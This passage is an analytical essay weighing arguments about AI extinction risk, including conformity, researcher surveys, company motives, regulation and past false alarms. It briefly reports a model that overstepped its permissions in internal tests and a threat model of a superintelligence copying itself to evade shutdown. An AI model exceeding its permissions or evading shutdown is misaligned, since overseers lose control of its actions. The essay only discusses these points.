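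Haworth's theory is plausible, but the threat seems to have weakened by November. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Conway distanced himself from the group in October. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, talked about human extinction in his victory speech. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters, who are mostly wary of AI, more than they fear the industry's money.

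Politicians also face pressure from the other side. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a newer group called Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose candidates the AI industry supports. A politician who thinks extinction warnings are silly may now keep that to himself. Comparing an anonymous survey of members of Congress with their public statements could show which side hides its views more.

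Such a survey would have to ask about the danger and the law separately. Jezos can imagine machines taking humanity's place and still oppose regulation, while Gary Marcus rejects the extinction scenario but wants much more work on safety. Even Leading the Future says it wants a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Andreessen has called the fear of killer AI superstitious, but Brockman's donation to the same committee doesn't show that he agrees.

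## The argument that dismissal spreads by conformity

A senator may keep quiet about AI because he fears an expensive advertising campaign. Most people don't face that threat, but they may be afraid of looking foolish. Some people who worry about AI think this fear explains much of the dismissal. In their view, people sound gullible if they take extinction warnings seriously and level-headed if they call them science fiction, so those who are worried tend to keep it to themselves.

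Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) made the best-known case that dismissal spreads by conformity in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, recommended the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). His argument starts from an experiment with smoke.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. Among students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three real subjects sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38 per cent).

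If those three subjects had each been as likely to report the smoke as they would have been alone, at least one would have reported it about 98 per cent of the time, because the chance of all three failing to report it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 per cent. Eight groups is a small sample, but luck is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, later studies broadly support the idea that people are slower to step in when others are present, though the strength of the effect depends on the circumstances.

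In an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky gives the two usual explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, where each person hopes somebody else will deal with the problem. The other is pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge what the rest of a group thinks because they can see only how the others behave. Each student tries to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried, so everyone sees calm faces. The same thing happens in a lecture when nobody asks a question and each listener assumes the others have understood.

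Yudkowsky thinks the students suspected a fire but were embarrassed to react. Katja Grace (2021), who has led several surveys of AI researchers, points out that Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation, that other people's calm persuades a person there is no danger. Subjects who stayed in the room reportedly said they had thought what they saw probably wasn't smoke. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, adds that people are less alert to their surroundings when others are present.

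The difference matters for AI because an anonymous survey would reveal worry that people hide out of embarrassment, but would show none if people had sincerely become calm by following one another.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky thinks people leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks silly for leaving. He predicts that there will be no such alarm before AGI arrives, only signs whose meaning people will always be able to dispute.

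Yudkowsky supports this with history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If these men couldn't foresee these advances, people who knew less had little chance. Yudkowsky also thinks AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and forget how fast the tools improve. In 2017 he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks about five years earlier.

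In MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay, a reader objected that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. The complaint is fair, since Yudkowsky chose two cases in which the pessimists were wrong. He accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but argues that a technology can look equally distant to most people whether it is fifty years away or two. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that AGI is far off, but not a reason to think it is near.

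As evidence of conformity, Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that AI wouldn't score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported about 70 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had been saying what would win applause, without any worked-out idea of how the field would progress.

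The silence is weaker evidence than he suggests, because he asked for the exact limit of what was possible, which is harder to name than something well beyond it. A woman can be sure she won't run a marathon next month without knowing the shortest distance she would fail to finish.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is a survey in which 352 researchers gave very different answers to two similar questions. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 per cent chance within 44 years. Others were asked when all occupations could be fully automated, and they put the same chance at 121 years. He thinks they couldn't make the estimate, so they said what sounded acceptable. But a reader of his essay noted that the second group had first answered questions about a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and may have given a later date for "all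 occupations" than for any of those jobs just to be consistent.

Yudkowsky also offers a test people can try on themselves. Someone might think AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within some number of years, and find this too uncertain to act on. If they would feel ready to act once everyone else gave the same estimate and agreed on what to do, he says, their hesitation was about other people and not about AI. The test is useful, but other people's agreement is also some evidence, so feeling more confident when they agree needn't be cowardice.

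### Concern that grew without an alarm

Since 2017, the extinction statement, Public First's campaign spending and Jon Ossoff's victory speech have made it hard to claim that nobody can raise AI risk without embarrassment.

Grace had expected something like this. She accepts that people show less fear when others are watching, but thinks this slows the growth of concern without stopping it. In her view, evidence builds up and a few brave people speak early despite the ridicule, which makes speaking easier for the next person. Her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, gives the examples of climate change, the ozone hole, COVID and nuclear weapons, all of which people came to take seriously without any single moment that made concern acceptable.

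Grace doubts that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky says. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths shop burned in 1979, all ten people who died had been in its restaurant, where some customers had refused to leave before finishing their meals. Grace isn't sure that social pressure explains the deaths, but people clearly ignore alarms.

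Yudkowsky also misjudged one sign in his essay. He wrote that some scientists would believe AGI was close only when an AI seemed smart in conversation, and he treated this as equivalent to AGI having arrived. ChatGPT impressed millions of people in conversation, and few of them thought it was AGI. The letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement both came out within months of its release. ChatGPT made worrying about AI much less embarrassing, but it wasn't a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense because it didn't settle the argument. He was right that the signs would remain disputable, but Grace was closer to right about how people would respond to them.

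A view that is respectable nationally can still be hard to voice within a particular group. A novelist whose friends are suing AI companies may find it awkward to say that a company's warning worries her, and an employee of an AI safety group may find it just as awkward to say that it doesn't worry him. The money behind Public First changes little for either of them. Conformity could therefore be producing dismissal in one group and alarm in another, and the anonymous surveys of AI researchers cover only one such group.

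### Denying what AI can do

People can also dismiss the danger by denying that AI works. *Capabilities Denial*, a post on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4 wrote at a user's request, applies its title to claims that AI systems are much less powerful than they are. People who worry about such denial think it could spread even as the systems improve.

In their account, dismissal begins with dislike of AI. Pew found that Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about five to one. People are often reluctant to grant any merit to something they dislike, and admitting that AI is capable can feel like advertising for companies they despise. Businesses notice that customers hate talking to machines, so they keep AI out of sight or install the cheapest version. People then deal mostly with bad AI, which confirms their low opinion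 of it.

At that point extinction warnings may backfire. Someone whose email program can't recognise spam might hear that AI could end the world and conclude that AI researchers are even sillier than she thought. If enough voters agree with her, politicians have less reason to regulate. But AI companies and their investors know what the systems can do and carry on despite public doubt, so denial might make AI harder to control without slowing it much.

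Dismissal of AI risk could plausibly spread by conformity, but there is little evidence so far that it does. Proponents of the idea point to Reddit users who insist that real videos of Chinese humanoid robots are fake, but some robot videos are computer-generated, so the suspicion isn't absurd. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, says the most common objection he hears from students and passers-by is that AI won't be very powerful. That shows the belief is common among the people he meets, but not how they came to hold it.

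People may also dismiss AI risk for reasons other than social pressure. Someone may have tried a chatbot in 2023, watched it fail at something easy and never gone back. Others didn't know how little computers could do before. ChatGPT looked like a slightly better Siri to someone who thought Siri already understood him, but it astonished a programmer who knew the tricks Siri relied on.

These explanations can be tested against the theory of denial. If people's knowledge of AI is out of date, spending an afternoon with a current system should change many of their minds. If dislike is the cause, the afternoon will change few minds, and a poll should show that the people most hostile to AI also think it least capable. It might well show the reverse, since people who fear for their jobs usually fear AI because they think it can do their work.

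### "Denial" as an accusation

The historian Rutger Bregman writes in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that climate denial was a problem of the right twenty years ago and that "AI denial is a problem of the left" today. Few people on the left want to resemble climate deniers, so a reader who doubts the warnings about AI may keep quiet to avoid the label. This is the same kind of pressure that Bregman's side says is spreading dismissal. Calling worried people "doomers" can likewise discourage them from voicing their concerns.

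The label "denial" suggests that the evidence has settled the question, so it fits some people better than others. It fits someone who says in 2026 that AI can't write working computer code, because anybody can check that. It fits less well when someone says AI won't kill everyone, because the evidence hasn't settled that forecast, and Hinton and LeCun disagree about it.

People who use the word "denial" also undermine Yudkowsky's argument. An essay in Persuasion compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which it says "loudly" announced its arrival, and likens those who miss AI's importance to someone studying molehills beside a mountain. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on such changes becoming obvious only afterwards. People would hardly need a fire alarm for AGI if its signs were as plain as the essay suggests. And if the signs are as disputable as Yudkowsky says, someone can read them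 differently without being in denial.

### Scarce in the journals

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues noted that critics of extinction warnings constantly appear in newspapers, interviews and blogs but rarely make their case in academic journals. They reconstructed three of the critics' arguments from public remarks, stated the premises and checked whether the conclusions followed. Uuk has a side in the dispute because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause, but readers can check the reasoning.

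Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar harms and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. One governor is also a small sample, and Kayser-Bril's later comparison of European documents suggests that talk of extinction did reach some politicians.

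According to the human frailty argument, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so governments should deal with those faults, as they have reason to do anyway, and needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human error would reduce many of the risks, but reply that finding out which errors could be fatal may require studying the extreme cases. And if every possible disaster counts as human error, the argument is no help in deciding what to do.

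**Checkpoints.** The psychologist Steven Pinker's response to the idea of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others say that a superintelligence would need people to supply it with power and chips, or that people could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money, hack into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They think halting development before a superintelligence exists is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. No leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

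Swoboda and colleagues' reply about the off switch depends on defining superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything. It works against someone who grants that such a machine could exist, as people who make the off-switch argument do for the sake of discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, wouldn't grant that. Swoboda and colleagues also quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" They add in a footnote that by 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, mainly from misuse.

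We would expect a shortage of journal articles if people were passing the arguments on without working them out, but also if scholars thought the warnings too weak to deserve a reply, just as few astronomers publish refutations of astrology. The shortage has since eased. Narayanan and Kapoor published their long essay a few months later, and it does not rely on any one of these three arguments alone.

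Conformity explains such sceptics poorly, especially those who disagree in front of people who are worried about AI. Under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called Sarah answered him point by point. She thought that human-like intelligence would need new concepts as well as bigger neural networks, and was confident that it wouldn't arrive within five to ten years using only ideas already published in 2017. Another sceptic commented on *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI is normal. This sceptic argued that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, because there are so many decades in which it could. That argument ignores how much money and effort is going into AI this decade, but the sceptic didn't adopt it by going along with other people on the forum.

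## Whether AI companies gain from warning about extinction

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

AI experts worried that AI could harm humanity before they had chatbots to promote, which suggests that companies didn't invent the danger of extinction to sell their products. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013, at least two years before OpenAI was founded. The experts gave about a one in three chance that machines as capable as people would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. "Bad" covers many outcomes short of extinction, and Bostrom, who was about to publish a book on the danger, wasn't neutral.

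Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, which listed dangers such as disinformation and cybersecurity but not extinction. He did tell the senators that AI could "go quite wrong", and he signed the extinction statement two weeks later. Still, if he had made up the threat to impress lawmakers, the hearing would have been a good place to raise it.

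Some people with no AI product to sell share the fear. In 2023 Lina Khan, a critic of the technology companies who headed the US Federal Trade Commission, put the risk at "maybe, like, 15 percent."

Employees are harder to judge because many of them own shares. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, compared it to a coin toss. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Palisade found these people through its own contacts and admits they aren't typical, so the interviews don't show how many of their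 colleagues agree.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

The best evidence about researchers outside the leading companies comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group through which Katja Grace has run four surveys since 2016. The latest is the survey of 1,580 researchers that Astral Codex Ten cites. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal the year before. About one in ten replied. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports them.

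In its main question, AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 per cent. Some respondents got other versions of the question, one of which covered only the next hundred years. Across all the versions, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

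In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers surveyed answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". The survey is still useful here because even a bad forecast can be sincere, and the answers show whether people who don't run AI companies share the fear.

Low response rates are a fair worry. Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, summarised the previous survey, which 15 per cent of those invited had answered. A reader of that summary objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might never have opened the survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.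 She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's.

For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer was about 50 per cent before the speakers began. If AI Impacts had mostly reached people like these, its figures should have been much higher.

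Even if everyone who didn't reply thinks AI poses no danger, about 760 published AI researchers still put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Few of those researchers are likely to be promoting a leading company's models. AI Impacts thinks staff of those companies were underrepresented, because the companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the wording of an earlier edition of AI Impacts' survey and the group's ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. A question that mentions extinction does prompt people to think about it. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*,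 Karanam, a member of the team, took this to suggest that they aren't concerned.

But a homeowner can think there is a 1 per cent chance of a fire, buy insurance, and still say she worries more about the mortgage. AI Impacts' respondents answered similarly. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In both surveys, then, researchers worry more about other things. The difference is over whether a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe counts as a concern.

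AI researchers have their own interests, since it is easier to win grants and students for a subject that seems important. But their survey answers are more mixed than a campaigner's would be. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. In 2024, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, and the same share said faster. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller survey from October 2026, in which nearly 40 per cent of 103 researchers wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed.

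The publicity of 2023 doesn't explain their fear either. Grace says the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023, although ChatGPT, the letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement had all come out in between. Company warnings may have contributed to the rise by the end of 2024, but a year of rapid progress in AI may have contributed too.

Specialists in AI risk are even more worried, though often about smaller disasters. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study in which 272 specialists considered 24 kinds of risk and judged that 18 had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continue. In the study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large.

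Some executives may still be pretending, since a survey of academics can't show what Altman or Dario Amodei privately believes. But the survey does remove the main reason for suspecting them, which was that nobody without a product to sell could seriously believe AI might cause extinction.

### Public fear and company revenue

Sincere warnings might still help to sell AI. Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in her Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that people argue more persuasively when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. A car dealer who admits that a model uses a lot of petrol may well be easier to believe about its brakes, but it is less obvious that AI companies would sell more by warning that their product could cause human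 extinction.

The public has heard the warnings, and many people distrust AI. In an NBC poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of people said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and in the network's exit poll in November two thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a survey in six Western countries that the polling company Public First (not the American election group of the same name) conducted within a week of Jacob Coxon's posts. Between 45 and 51 per cent of people in each country wanted to pause work on more powerful AI, and between 31 and 40 per cent wanted it to continue. A company trying to sell AI by frightening people would not want about half of them to favour a pause.

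Fear doesn't seem to stop people from using AI, however. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. So a company that warns about extinction may lose fewer customers than we might expect. But the poll isn't evidence that warnings attract customers, since people who find a chatbot helpful already have a reason to use it.

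Critics might answer that the warnings are meant for investors, and point to how much AI companies' revenue and value have grown since 2023. But the models also became much more useful over those years, and businesses were anxious to keep up with competitors who had bought them. Revenue would probably have soared even if nobody had mentioned extinction, though we can't test this.

A company can evidently profit from the AI boom while reassuring people about the risks. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, rose in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not warn about extinction during that time, and in 2023 he said that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that year that he wasn't worried about human-level AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has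 long played down the danger. This comparison isn't decisive, because Nvidia sells its chips to the companies that give the warnings and would share in any money that fear brought them.

OpenAI has also used agreements to restrict what departing employees could say about the company. Swoboda and colleagues take these agreements as a sign that it wanted less talk of every kind of harm. If warnings from former employees made OpenAI more valuable, it would have had little reason to restrict them, though it may have wanted to choose which warnings the public heard.

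Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from any of this. They could show professional investors an AI company's accounts and products, also show half of the investors an extinction warning from its chief executive, and ask them all what they would pay for the shares.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, critics applied the marketing argument to a warning about hacking rather than extinction, which outsiders could partly check. Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found previously unknown flaws in operating systems and other widely used software, and that criminals could do great damage with it. The company let only a few approved companies use the model, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could fix their software first.

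Olson compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public. She admitted that, without insight into the model, it was hard to judge how far the company was exaggerating. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", an accusation critics had made against him since 2023.

A competitor's behavior and independent testing both suggest that the danger of Anthropic's Mythos model was not mainly a sales pitch. OpenAI soon had a comparable tool, and it restricted access too, when it could have sold to the customers Anthropic turned away. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results for Mythos. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that progress on the institute's hacking tasks was running ahead of the earlier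 trend.

OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence than the institute's tests. If restricting Mythos had made Anthropic look formidable, OpenAI might have wanted the same effect. The institute has no model to sell, though it does have a budget to defend and has reason to find AI worth testing.

The tests measured what Mythos could do, not Anthropic's motives. The company may have been cautious, enjoyed the attention before a share sale, or lacked the computing power to serve everybody, and more than one of these may be true. But a customer deciding whether to patch her software needed to know only whether the flaws were real, and Altman's remark didn't help her find out.

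### Laws the companies opposed and supported

If companies warn of extinction to get regulation that protects them, we would expect them to support such regulation when a legislature proposes it. California nearly enacted some in 2024, but its governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic AI risk. It would have required developers to write safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them if one of those models caused a catastrophe.

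OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered his own company, xAI.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is some evidence against the theory that it wanted to be regulated. A year earlier, Altman had asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful models. A critic can reply that a company seeking protection from competitors would support licensing, which would keep newcomers out, and oppose SB 1047, which put its burdens on the biggest developers and left small ones alone. That reply is reasonable, and it makes the theory more precise. If the theory is right, the companies will support rules that are harder on small competitors than on themselves, and oppose the rest.

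Anthropic doesn't quite fit that prediction. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These requirements don't apply to a start-up with a small model. Anthropic already published such plans, so it may have expected the law to cost it less than it would cost its larger competitors, but that is a modest advantage compared with keeping competitors out of the market.

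There is better evidence that warnings get policymakers to listen to the companies. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for caution with the most powerful models and announced discussions with the leading AI laboratories about testing and safety. A company that helps to design the tests can steer them towards what it already does well. Swoboda and colleagues make the related point that executives have resisted binding rules while recommending self-regulation.

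AI companies disagree about regulation, so it is misleading to say that "the industry" wants it. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections. A company's warnings about extinction are also a poor guide to which laws it will support. OpenAI, which has warned of extinction, and Meta, which has mostly dismissed the risk, both opposed SB 1047.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

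Researchers have tested the claim about distraction more directly than the others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

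Each person read either five news headlines with short introductions or none. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another's described harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's described benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but as little as possible in style. They asked everyone to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also asked how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

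The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms also rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. In every group of the third experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, people thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms more likely.

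One result did favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the stricter standard that Hoes and Gilardi applied because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. When they repeated the test on the larger group in June, they found no drop.

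The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss the problem of biased software. But people answering a questionnaire can rate every danger highly, while newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited. Participants also spent only a few minutes reading the headlines, and years of exposure might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

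Institutions' priorities were mixed in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects connected with extinction. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms, though people who work on those harms could fairly reply that prime ministers don't usually attend those other meetings.

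Extinction would also be an odd way to distract voters from problems such as unemployment, because it doesn't hold people's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

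### Pauses as publicity

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly stopped some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026, which bears on critics' frequent claim that the companies would stop if they believed their own warnings. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after several security incidents involving its AI agents, it halted part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

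Delays like these cost money because expensive computers may stand idle or do less valuable work, and customers may go to a competitor. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, wrote that safety was becoming a more immediate limit on developing the leading models. That is a change from 2023, when none of the leading companies paused.

A costly act can still be publicity. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion loses $2 billion by delaying a model. If the delay made investors think the company was more responsible, or its models more powerful, and they valued it 0.5% more highly as a result, the company would be worth $5 billion more. So we can't judge from the size of a sacrifice whether it was sincere unless we also know what the company expected to gain from it.

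The details suggest that OpenAI didn't expect to gain much. A good advertisement would present the model as dangerously brilliant and the company as firmly in control of it. A model that oversteps its permissions makes the company look less in control, which could worry a bank or hospital considering giving the model access to its files. The news about GPT-6.1 also reached the public through a newspaper, whereas a company that wanted credit for its restraint would more likely have announced it. OpenAI could have leaked the news deliberately, but it would have been a strange thing to leak.

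A company might also pause for reasons other than publicity or fear of extinction. Its lawyers might recommend a pause after a run of security failures, for example. The pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic took particular faults seriously enough to lose some money over them, but not whether they would give up much more. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need their competitors to agree to a slowdown first, and that any one of them could stop on its own. It would be very hard to dismiss a pause as marketing if it lasted a year and the company lost its customers to competitors.

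## What past alarms say about the odds that this one is false

A warning can be sincere, bring its author no profit, and still be false. People who compare fear of AI to fear of comics think the warnings about AI are most likely false, because most past alarms about new technology were. They are arguing from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Doctors reason this way when they assume that a headache isn't caused by a brain tumour, since very few headaches are.

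People who study alarms about technology have far fewer cases than the doctor, who can rely on millions of recorded headaches. They also disagree about which cases to count and which alarms were false.

### Which past cases to count

Comparing AI to radio, comics and video games treats it as a new medium. Most fears about new media now look exaggerated, although Orben's work suggests that some faded before anyone had tested them. But AI could belong with industrial hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol, where warnings were ignored for years and proved right, or with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which frightened many of the scientists who understood them best.

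It is hard to say how often alarms about weapons have been false, because a danger can be real and still not come about. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but few people would call the fear of nuclear war a false alarm.

Different fears about AI belong in different classes. Worries about pupils' essays fit with the media panics, but an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers is more like an industrial accident or a weapon. Someone who chooses the class after making up her mind can pick one that supports her view, so she should decide beforehand which features matter. An extinction warning concerns irreversible physical harm, and many specialists take it seriously, so industrial hazards, weapons and pathogens are better comparisons than the panic over comics, though none is an exact match.

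### Lists of panics and lists of ignored warnings

Even within one class, most published lists can't supply a base rate, because their compilers chose alarms by how they turned out. Grady and Castro collected fears about the phonograph and jazz because those fears now look silly. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies of hazards that governments had been slow to deal with, and in every case the warning had been right. Someone who read only one of these lists would conclude that alarms are nearly always false or nearly always true, depending on the list.

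To count fairly, a researcher would list every warning that appeared in a single source, such as one newspaper in 1975, and only then check which came true. The list would have to include warnings that everyone has since forgotten, which may be the majority.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's editors knew that the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* was one-sided. They had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume (2013), two researchers looked for such cases themselves.

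Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the danger didn't exist. They sorted the cases as follows.

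| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a 1976 swine flu scare, a feared return of a maize disease in 1971, and American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that governments worry too much about false alarms and too little about missed dangers.

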